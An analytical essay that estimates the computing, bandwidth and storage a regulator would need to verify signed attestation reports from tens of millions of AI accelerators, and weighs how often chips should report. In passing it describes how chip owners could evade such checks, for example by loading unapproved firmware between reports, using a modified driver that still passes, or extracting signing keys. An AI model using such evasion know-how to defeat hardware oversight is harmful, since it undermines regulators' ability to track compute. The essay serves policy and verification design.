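# Estimating the Verification Load of Attesting All Frontier AI Accelerators

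## What an attestation report is and how verifier load is calculated

Remote attestation lets one computer obtain signed evidence of another's hardware, loaded software and configuration. Cloud customers use it to check a rented machine before they send it confidential data. Nvidia supports remote attestation on its H100 graphics processor (GPU), one of the accelerators, or AI chips, that companies use to train and run large AI models.

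Some researchers who study AI regulation want governments to use the same mechanism to keep track of advanced chips. In the most complete version of this proposal, every accelerator would send a signed report about itself at a fixed interval to a central regulator, which would check and store it. No such regulator exists. Estimating whether one could handle the reports takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs are uncertain. The estimate starts with the contents of a single report and the work needed to check it.

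### One GPU, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out the usual vocabulary. An attester is a device that produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make decisions, such as whether to let the device onto a network. A chip's attestation report is the signed evidence it produces. If a regulator collected these reports, each chip would be an attester and the regulator would probably be both verifier and relying party.

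The exchange starts with a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its report. Because nobody can predict the nonce, a report that contains it must be newer than the nonce, so an operator cannot pass off an old report made when the chip was in order. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes a flow in which the customer's own software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits. A regulator would want to issue its own nonces, because an operator who chose them could prepare reports in advance.

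The chip then signs the report with an attestation key. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key, the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100 and destroys every other copy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from IBM and Ohio State University, found that an H100 derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes. Each report holds 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

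The verifier first checks the certificate chain, a series of certificates in which the holder of each key signs the certificate of the next. Gu and colleagues found five certificates on the H100, for the attestation key, the individual device, the Nvidia authority that provisions devices, the chip model and Nvidia's root key. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks the signature on each link. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, for instance after a key leaked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Nvidia runs a real-time OCSP service, according to its *API Documentation*. One attestation involves several OCSP queries.

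Once the verifier has checked the certificate chain, it can trust the attestation key and use it to check the signature on the report. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the approved measurements for that driver and that VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics card). Nvidia publishes these values as signed files, each with its own certificate chain that the verifier must also check. If any measurement falls outside the approved values, the GPU is not in the expected state. Nertney notes that a verifier can cache these files because a given file never changes. This reduces load because, if a hundred thousand chips run the same driver, the verifier can check the file once and reuse it, with an occasional query to make sure that Nvidia has not revoked it.

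Finally, the verifier records a result. Nvidia's remote service, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* presents alongside separate services for reference values and revocation, returns a signed token with an expiry time. A regulator could use such results under what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the chip's operator takes the report to the manufacturer's verifier and then presents the signed result to the regulator. This leaves the regulator with far less to check, but it moves the work to the manufacturer and requires the regulator to trust the manufacturer's result. The load estimates here assume the more demanding arrangement, in which a verifier run by or for the regulator checks every report.

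Birkholz and colleagues also describe composite devices, in which one component collects the evidence of the others and forwards it. A server with eight GPUs could send one bundle instead of eight messages, which would reduce the number of connections. But each GPU would still sign its own report and the verifier would still have to check eight signatures, so the load is still counted as one report per chip.

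### What a report proves

A report that passes every check proves which chip produced it and how that chip is configured. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a verification result, includes the hardware model, a unique device identifier, and the driver and VBIOS versions. Other fields record whether secure boot is on (so that the chip loads only firmware signed by Nvidia), whether debugging is enabled, and whether the nonce and measurements match. No field records what program the chip is running, who is using the chip, where it is or how many operations it has performed. An H100 in a given configuration should yield the same measurements whether it is training a frontier model or simulating the weather.

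Despite their name, the "driver" measurements also seem to leave out the kernel driver, the host software that controls the GPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a developer reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A forum exchange is thin evidence, but the developer's test is easy to repeat.

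Evidence about the host's software has to come from the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, a remote party checks the GPU's report together with an Intel processor's signed quote covering the virtual machine. A regulator that wanted both would have more to check for each server. The CPU's quote covers only the software present at launch, so it does not cover a program that a user starts afterwards unless the operator has built that program into the measured image.

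Attesting the workload itself remains a research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists as an open challenge how to verify workload code, and the location of models and data, when the operator may be trying to obscure them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and identifies the lack of support for confidential computing across several GPUs as a further obstacle. Some of that support now exists, since the Blackwell benchmark describes encrypted links between the GPUs of a multi-GPU system, though such a system is much smaller than a frontier training cluster.

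A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier issued that number. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have produced the signed values long before, for example at boot, and that its state can change immediately after signing. The regulator has no evidence from the chip between reports, so choosing a reporting interval is largely a matter of deciding how long that gap may last.

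The procedure is also less useful to a regulator than to a cloud customer. A customer who receives no valid report avoids harm by withholding the confidential data. A regulator who receives no report can't tell whether the cause is a power cut, a broken network card or smuggling. According to Nertney, Nvidia's protections do not cover denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks. A chip's owner is well placed to attempt either.

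### The regulator as a proposal

So far the idea of chips reporting to a government exists in research papers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chip owners and data centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and estimates that this would take less than a year to set up. Such a registry relies on what owners declare, and signed reports would be one way to check those declarations. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss hardware that would verifiably report how much computation a training run used, how its cluster was connected and where the chips were, and they list open research questions for each. Baker and colleagues include security features inside AI chips as one of six layers of verification, alongside network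 taps, sensors and sources such as whistleblowers, and warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

Ansari surveyed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported computing figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari rates remote attestation as a near-term option where it builds on existing commercial hardware, but attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still requires research and development.

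### The load formulas

The load on the verifier follows from four short formulas and an allowance for peaks. The first gives the average rate at which reports arrive:

R = N / T

Here N is the number of chips and T is the reporting interval in seconds. The remaining quantities all build on R:

C = R × k / v

B = R × s

S = B × D

C is the number of processor cores that the signature checks would occupy, k is the number of checks per report, and v is the number of checks one core completes per second. B is the incoming bandwidth in bytes per second, and s is the size of a report in bytes, including the certificates sent with it. S is the storage in bytes, and D is the retention time in seconds.

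These are averages, and a service that can handle only the average will fail whenever reports bunch together. The operator therefore multiplies the cores and the bandwidth by a peak factor p, the highest arrival rate divided by the average rate:

provisioned cores = p × C, and provisioned bandwidth = p × B

Storage needs no such factor, since the total number of reports in a year is the same however unevenly they arrive.

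The example below uses one data centre with 1,000 chips that report hourly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests 1 megawatt of power use as a possible threshold for registration and equates it with about 1,000 H100s, so this is roughly the smallest site such a rule would cover. The values for k, v, s, D and p are round numbers assumed for illustration.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
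|---|---|---|
| Chips | N | 1,000 |
| Reporting interval | T | 3,600 seconds |
| Average arrival rate | R | 0.28 reports per second |
| Checks per report | k | 10 |
| Checks per second per core | v | 1,000 |
| Cores in use, on average | C | 0.0028 |
| Bytes per report | s | 10,000 |
| Average bandwidth | B | 2,800 bytes per second |
| Retention time | D | 1 year, or 31.5 million seconds |
| Storage | S | 88 gigabytes |
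| Peak factor | p | 60 |

If 1,000 chips each report once an hour, one report arrives every 3.6 seconds on average, or 24,000 a day. The estimate allows ten signature checks per report. The H100's chain implies five of these, four on the certificates below the root and one on the report, and the other five leave room for signed revocation responses and reference files. Checking signatures would take about 0.3 per cent of a single core, and a year of complete reports would fit on an ordinary laptop. The peak factor of 60 corresponds to a crude schedule in which all 1,000 chips report during the first minute of every hour. Reports then arrive at 16.7 per second, which still takes a sixth of a core and about 170 kilobytes per second.

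Every formula is linear in the number of chips, N, so if the estimate of N is off by a factor of two, every result is off by the same factor. The formula for cores includes only signature arithmetic, not parsing, database writes or time spent waiting for a revocation service to respond.

The estimates for a real fleet assume 5, 30 or 100 million chips, reporting daily, hourly or every minute. The sections below explain these choices. The load ranges from about 58 reports per second, for 5 million chips reporting daily, to about 1.7 million, for 100 million chips reporting every minute. Fleet size accounts for a factor of 20 in that range and the interval for a factor of 1,440, so the regulator's choice of interval affects the load much more than uncertainty about the number of chips. The base case is 30 million chips reporting hourly, or about 8,300 reports per second.

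Nvidia's service keeps each processed nonce for 24 hours, with a hash of the device's certificate key, so that it can reject a second use. At the base-case rate, the same practice would mean storing 720 million entries at any moment, or about 46 gigabytes of memory if each entry took 64 bytes (an assumed size). Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a distributor periodically sends all devices a new shared identifier, which they include in their reports in place of individual nonces. The verifier then needs to store only the last few identifiers, however many chips there are.

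## How many accelerators would have to report

Every load formula uses N, the number of chips, but nobody keeps a public register of them. Chip makers seldom disclose unit sales, so the most complete figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that infers sales from revenue, estimated prices and analysts' reports. Published totals come in several units, and confusing them can cause an error of a factor of two or more, on top of the uncertainty in the data.

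### Chips, dies, H100-equivalents and racks

A die is a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers mount one or more dies in a package, usually with memory, and the load formulas count each package as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have two dies per package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reads this as 3 million packages, because small print on Huang's slide gave two GPUs per Blackwell chip. On Huang's count, an NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell packages, contains 144 GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's publication, claims to count such parts by die but gives 72 GPUs for the same rack. If a regulator expected reports from 6 million GPUs and 3 million packages each sent one, half the fleet would appear to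 be missing.

H100-equivalents measure computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them would count as 2.3 million but send only a million reports. The H20, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, counts as about 0.15. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips was higher, since many of them are weaker than an H100.

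Nvidia and its partners sell H100s in servers of eight, and most Blackwells go into NVL72 racks of 72. The number of servers or racks matters only if one machine in each forwards the reports of all the chips there.

### Chips sold up to October 2025

Epoch AI's table gives estimated units for each chip type in each quarter since 2022. Its rows add up to about 20.7 million chips.

| Maker | Chips as published (millions) | Chips after the Amazon correction (millions) | H100-equivalents after the correction (millions) |
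|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Google | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | 20.7 | 19.6 | 17.3 |

Nvidia's and Google's rows run to about the end of October 2025 and AMD's to the end of September, while Amazon's and Huawei's cover the whole year.

The correction concerns Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that two campuses Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It takes these to be about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match the following month, according to its *Changelog*. The quarterly table above predates the cut, and subtracting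 1.1 million chips brings the total to 19.6 million.

The number of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, is still uncertain. The table lists 1 million of them for 2024, but Epoch AI now estimates 200,000 to 1 million, so the total could be up to another 0.8 million too high.

Nvidia's count is the most reliable, because Huang's disclosures provide a check. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200), compared with Huang's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, compared with his 3 million. These errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate of 6.8 million is within 3 per cent of the disclosed 7 million. Google discloses no volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and the estimated price of each TPU. The 90 per cent intervals are wide. For the TPU v5e in the third quarter of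 2024, the median is 358,000 chips and the interval runs from 216,000 to 535,000. Adding many such estimates cancels some of the error, but not the error from assumptions shared by every quarter, such as Broadcom's profit margin.

The table omits several makers. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq also make accelerators. Epoch AI believes the makers it leaves out account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Their share of chips may be larger, since most of Meta's are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. The table also omits Cambricon, a Chinese maker that sold about 135,000 AI chips in 2024 and 2025 together.

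Retired chips, by contrast, make the table's count too high, because it adds up sales without subtracting chips that have failed or been replaced. About 3.2 million chips were sold in 2022 and 2023, and Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between three and six years, so some have probably left service already and more will have by the end of 2026. Their retirement has a negligible effect on total computing power because the old chips are weak, but it matters for a count of devices, where an A100 counts as much as a Blackwell.

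### From 20 million to the end of 2026

The data for Nvidia, Google and AMD stop two or three months before the end of 2025. At their third-quarter pace, they would have sold another 1.4 million chips by the end of December, bringing the total to about 21 million. The 2026 estimate is less certain, and two methods give different answers.

One method assumes that unit sales did not grow. If the five makers sold as many chips in each quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, they would sell 9.8 million that year and bring the total to nearly 31 million. For Google this assumption looks about right. The November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the 781,000 of a year earlier. That is about 65 per cent more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000.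 Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If TPU shipments rise in proportion and the first quarter resembled the second, Google receives about 2.8 million TPUs in 2026, slightly fewer than if sales had stayed flat. This estimate is loose because the revenue figure also covers networking chips and other customers' processors.

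The other method estimates the number of chips from their computing power. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total for the makers it includes, so that total is about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate continues through 2026, about 33 million H100-equivalents will be added that year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, typical of Blackwells and of the TPUs shipped in the third quarter, that is 13 million chips. Amazon's and Huawei's chips are weaker, and if they lower the average to 2, it is 16.5 million. The total at the end of 2026 would then be between 34 and 38 million.

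The working figure of 30 million therefore looks low. A central estimate of 34 million, which is only a judgement between the two methods, is 13 per cent higher, and the upper end is about 25 per cent higher. At 34 million chips, the hourly base case would rise from 8,300 to 9,400 reports a second. But these estimates count chips sold, and only chips in service would report. Retirements could remove up to about 3 million, and some chips delivered in late 2026 will still be uninstalled at the end of the year. Counting the makers missing from the estimates would add some chips back. Those makers now include OpenAI, whose first chip Broadcom has begun to ship, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Given these offsetting errors, 30 million is a fair round number for the end of 2026, though it is more likely too low than too high.

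### Why units grow more slowly than computing power

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022 and found that it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Applying that rate to the number of chips would be a serious mistake, since 30 million chips would become 99 million in a year.

The number of chips grows much more slowly than their total computing power because most of the growth comes from more powerful chips. Nvidia sold an estimated 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024, mostly H100s and H200s, and 1.03 million a year later, mostly Blackwells. Although it sold 3 per cent fewer chips, the computing power sold nearly tripled, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents. Customers spent about 70 per cent more, at the prices Epoch AI assumes. A Blackwell B200 costs roughly one and a half times as much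 as an H100 and performs two and a half times as many operations. Similarly, 800,000 TPUs provided about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.8 million for nearly as many chips a year earlier.

Each new generation of chips reduces the regulator's work per unit of computing power, because checking a report takes the same effort however powerful the chip is, and fewer reports are needed. A shift to smaller, cheaper accelerators would have the opposite effect. Google's v5e has a fifth of the computing power of an H100, so the 2.4 million in the table amount to less than half a million H100-equivalents.

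### Which chips count as "frontier"

The base case includes every data-centre accelerator, whoever owns it. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. It also counts Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, as zero because it lacks information. A law would have to specify whether it covers such products.

A regulator could instead cover only chips above a performance threshold. The table below applies four thresholds to the corrected count for October 2025.

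| Chips covered | Number (millions) | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the table | 19.6 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 0.2 of an H100 | 14.4 | 73% | 95% |
| At least 0.5 of an H100 | 12.1 | 62% | 90% |
| At least one H100 | 7.7 | 39% | 69% |
| At least two H100s | 2.7 | 14% | 39% |

A low threshold that left out the weakest 5.2 million chips, mainly Google's v5e, the H20 and Amazon's first generation, would cut the number of reports by a quarter and lose only 5 per cent of the computing power. Higher thresholds would leave out more computing power, and small differences in specification can change the count substantially. Google's v6e is rated at 0.93 of an H100, so lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 would raise the number of covered chips from 7.7 million to about 10.1 million. A maker could also design a chip to fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia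 did with the H20 to comply with American export rules. Nearly all the AI chips Nvidia now sells exceed one H100, as do most new TPUs, so even if the threshold stayed fixed at one H100, it would probably cover 15 million chips or more by the end of 2026.

Another definition covers the chips that the leading AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that others use much of the world's AI computing power, though OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025. On that evidence, the definition would cover fewer than 15 million of the 30 million chips, and probably far fewer.

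A chip's report does not show who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimating the chips OpenAI uses by taking the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres and dividing it among Nvidia's models in proportion to their sales. This method is good enough for research but does not identify individual devices. A cloud company can rent the same GPU to a frontier developer one week and to a bank the next, so a regulator would need rental records it could trust, or would have to cover all the chips that clouds rent out. The second option would bring the count back towards the full fleet.

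Ownership is easier to establish, and it is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The regulator could reach most of the fleet through these five companies. But a rule limited to them would leave out almost 30 per cent of computing power, including chips that other developers buy for themselves, and would give developers a reason to move to smaller providers. A definition that covers every data-centre accelerator would require more reports, but it is the only one of these definitions that a regulator could apply from sales records alone, without knowing what a chip is used for or who uses it.

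### One report per chip, server or component

The number of reports also depends on which devices sign them and which send them. The table below compares different arrangements for the base case of 30 million chips.

| Reporting unit | Number of units | Messages per second, if hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 72-GPU rack | 417,000 | 116 |
| 8-GPU server | 3.75 million | 1,040 |
| Chip | 30 million | 8,300 |
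| Die, if every package had two | 60 million | 16,700 |
| Every attesting component, at 3.1 per chip | 94 million | 26,000 |

The figures for racks and servers are lower bounds because they assume that the whole fleet has the same layout, but H100s and most TPUs do not sit in 72-GPU racks. These racks are spreading quickly, however. According to Nvidia, by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72s a week, or about 72,000 GPUs. Bundling reports saves the regulator no signature checks unless the rack checks its own reports first and forwards only a result.

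A rule could also require more than one signature per chip. Other programmable parts in the same machine, such as a network card or management controller (a small computer administrators use to control a server remotely), could interfere with the accelerator or its reports if compromised. Switches and network cards could also provide evidence of how many chips work together, which an accelerator's own report does not contain. The number of these parts that can sign a report today varies by product, so the figure of 3.1 illustrates a strict future rule.

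In an assumed layout, a rack with 72 GPUs has 225 signing components, or 3.1 per GPU. These are the GPUs, 36 CPUs (one for every two GPUs, the ratio in Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems), 72 network cards, 18 switch chips and 27 management controllers, one for each of 18 computing trays and 9 switch trays. An 8-GPU server with two CPUs, four switch chips, eight network cards and one controller has 23, or 2.9 per GPU. A regulator that left out the network cards would need about two signatures per GPU in either case.

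### The cases of 5 and 100 million

The 5 million chip case represents a narrow rule or an early stage of a broad one. In October 2025 there were 2.7 million chips with at least twice the power of an H100, and makers were adding about a million a quarter, so a rule covering only these chips would have reached 5 million around the middle of 2026. A rule covering only newly sold chips would pass 5 million in about six months at the 2025 rate of sales. A rule limited to the largest sites would also cover about this many. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held roughly 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and seven campuses of that size would hold 5 million.

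The case of 100 million covers both growth in the number of accelerators and a broader reporting rule. Starting from 34 million chips at the end of 2026, with 13 million sold that year, the total would pass 100 million in mid-2029 if unit sales grew by 50 per cent a year, in early 2030 at 25 per cent, and in early 2032 with no growth. These dates ignore retirements, which would delay them, perhaps by years in the slower cases. A rule requiring a signature from every attesting component could take effect much sooner, and would bring the count to about 94 million with no more accelerators than in the base case.

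## How often each accelerator would report

Moving from daily to hourly reports multiplies the regulator's work by 24. A short interval is worth the extra work only if what the regulator is watching can change quickly and officials can respond quickly when it does. Researchers and legislators have suggested five main purposes for chip reporting, each of which implies a different interval: keeping an inventory, checking location, checking the firmware a chip started with, renewing a licence to operate, and gathering evidence about workloads.

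### Inventory and location

A chip inventory changes slowly, since owners usually buy, move and scrap chips in batches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes locating chips once, through declarations and inspections, and then making sure they stay put, using security cameras or mechanisms on the chips. A monthly report would be enough to confirm that a chip still exists and holds its key. For 30 million chips, that is about 12 reports a second.

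A chip's location can change within days. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes timing signals between a chip and "landmark" servers in known places. GPS is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Grunewald, a researcher, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a reply can only rule out that the chip is further away than this limit. A slow reply is ambiguous, because network congestion also delays signals. If three landmarks each time a signed reply, one daily check creates three signatures, as many as a report every eight hours.

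The legislation closest to requiring such checks is the US Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from diverting exported chips to China. The version published by the office of Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. By early December, the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed had given it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

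The June text, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to issue a final rule. The rule could accept periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks that use signals to landmark servers. "Attestation" here means a company's statement about its stock, so this option would produce no signed reports from chips. The definition sets no interval for "periodic", and the Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

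The text would also keep the government's load small. The final rule may require companies to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so companies would not need to report successful checks. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

The feasibility of running such checks at scale was disputed for most of 2026. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the rules. Nvidia has since announced that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking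 software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a central system of location checks, with inspectors following up its leads. Inspectors need time to reach a foreign data centre, so it would rarely matter whether they learned of a missing chip an hour or a day after it vanished. Smugglers also want chips for years of use. If a chip with a four-year working life disappeared just after a weekly check, they would have it for less than half a per cent of that life before the next check. Weekly location checks would probably be enough, and daily checks would be generous.

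### Firmware and licences

Firmware measurements change mainly when a chip restarts or loads new firmware, so it makes sense to report them at each restart. Assuming chips restart once a month on average, 30 million chips would again produce about 12 reports a second.

But an owner who loads unapproved firmware can keep the chip from reporting the restart, leaving the regulator unaware of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) notes that an owner could also delay installing the required firmware until just before an inspection, and proposes having chips attest at an earlier date that they have updated. Chips therefore need to report on a schedule as well as at restart. O'Gara and colleagues include monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components of hardware-enabled mechanisms. If such a counter recorded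 every restart, and unapproved firmware could not alter it, a daily report would reveal any restart since the day before.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip's firmware disables it unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence term, which could be a day or a year, would therefore set how often the chip must report to keep working. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot set back, and O'Gara and colleagues likewise list real-time clocks among the components.

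A licence can also cover an amount of computation instead of a period of time. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security circuits on the chip hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. Ansari also cites a RAND analysis which found that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, so a licence could set a maximum. Ansari considers these counters weak protection against a hostile owner, because firmware interfaces give access to them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

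Under an allowance, the reporting interval depends on how heavily the chip is used. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at peak. A licence for 10^21 operations would last 12 days at that speed and 33 days at 35 per cent of it, while an idle chip would never need to renew. Smaller allowances would give the regulator more chances to refuse renewal. With 10^20 operations per licence, the same chip at 35 per cent of peak would need to renew every 3.3 days.

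Short licences, unlike ordinary reports, make chips depend on the regulator staying online. If every licence lasted an hour, a longer outage would stop every chip in the scheme. This risk favours licences that last weeks and are renewed well before they expire. Huizenga's text also gives no support for licensing, since it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch.

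### Evidence about workloads

Today's attestation reports do not reveal what a chip is computing. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, copies whatever part of a neural network's weights is in the chip's memory and computes a hash of the copy. The owner keeps the copy. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a central server, in which case it must wait for an acknowledgement before resuming. An inspector can later demand the matching weights and the records of the training run that produced them.

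Shavit sets the rate at 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. At that rate, 30 million chips would send 35 messages a second. The rate is low because each snapshot briefly freezes the chip, and in a synchronised training run the other chips may have to wait for it. In a run on 100,000 chips, this rate would cause an interruption about every 9 seconds, while hourly snapshots from each chip would cause 28 a second.

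More frequent snapshots would also add almost nothing to the chance of detection. Shavit assumes that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and want a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one in 30 days. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is 0.95 times the share of all chips that took part. The number of inspections needed, n, is then

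n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q)

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. That is 0.04 per cent of a stock of 10 million chips, so q is about 0.00038 and inspectors would need to examine roughly 6,000 chips over the year. If every chip took snapshots hourly, each chip in the run would be certain to hold evidence, but inspectors would still need to examine about 5,700. The formula assumes a run at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit does not show a violation.

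Shavit includes physical inspection because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation and firmware checks, but would probably leave visible damage. The other main proposals also deal with slow processes. Baker and colleagues aim their verification methods at the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would still be under way at the next weekly report.

### The gap between reports

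Each report covers only one moment. If a chip reported daily, its owner could send a valid report, restart the chip with unapproved firmware, use it for most of the day, and restore the approved firmware before the next report. Hourly reporting would leave less than an hour for this, including two restarts, which would make it pointless for most work.

Comparing the gap between reports with the length of a frontier training run shows how much a shorter interval would add. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed. The chips would perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, and the run would take 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days.

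| Reporting interval | Reports per chip during the run | Reports from all 100,000 chips | Longest gap, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 33 | 3.3 million | 3% |
| Hourly | about 800 | 79 million | 0.13% |
| Every minute | about 48,000 | 4.8 billion | 0.002% |

Even the 800 hourly reports from one chip would show only that it was online and correctly configured each time it reported, not that it was training a model. Hourly reports would show sooner than daily ones that a chip had gone offline, and would leave less time to change its firmware between reports. They would also record more precisely when chips were available, which could help to check other evidence, such as a cloud company's billing records.

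More frequent reporting does not help against an owner who has extracted a chip's private key, because the owner can sign a correct answer to every nonce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting this key as the main security problem for location reports.

A running total would avoid much of the problem with gaps. If a chip signed a tamper-proof count of all the operations it had performed, the difference between any two reports would show how much it did between them, whether they were a day or a month apart. In the example above, each chip's count would rise by 10^21 over the 33 days. Such a count would suit what the same work calls compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run. The count would not show whether the operations were for training or something else, and Ansari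 rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development.

### Fixed schedules and random challenges

The regulator could challenge each chip at random instead of on a timetable, for instance with a probability of 10 per cent each day. The chance that a chip escapes challenge for 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so a chip that can no longer answer correctly has about a 96 per cent chance of being caught within 30 days. For 30 million chips, the average load is 35 reports a second, a tenth of the load from daily reporting. Shavit's snapshots occur at the same rate.

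The load falls simply because chips report less often. A fixed report every ten days would create the same load and work better for chips that go missing permanently. It would be certain to expose a missing chip within ten days, while random challenges would have only a 65 per cent chance of doing so.

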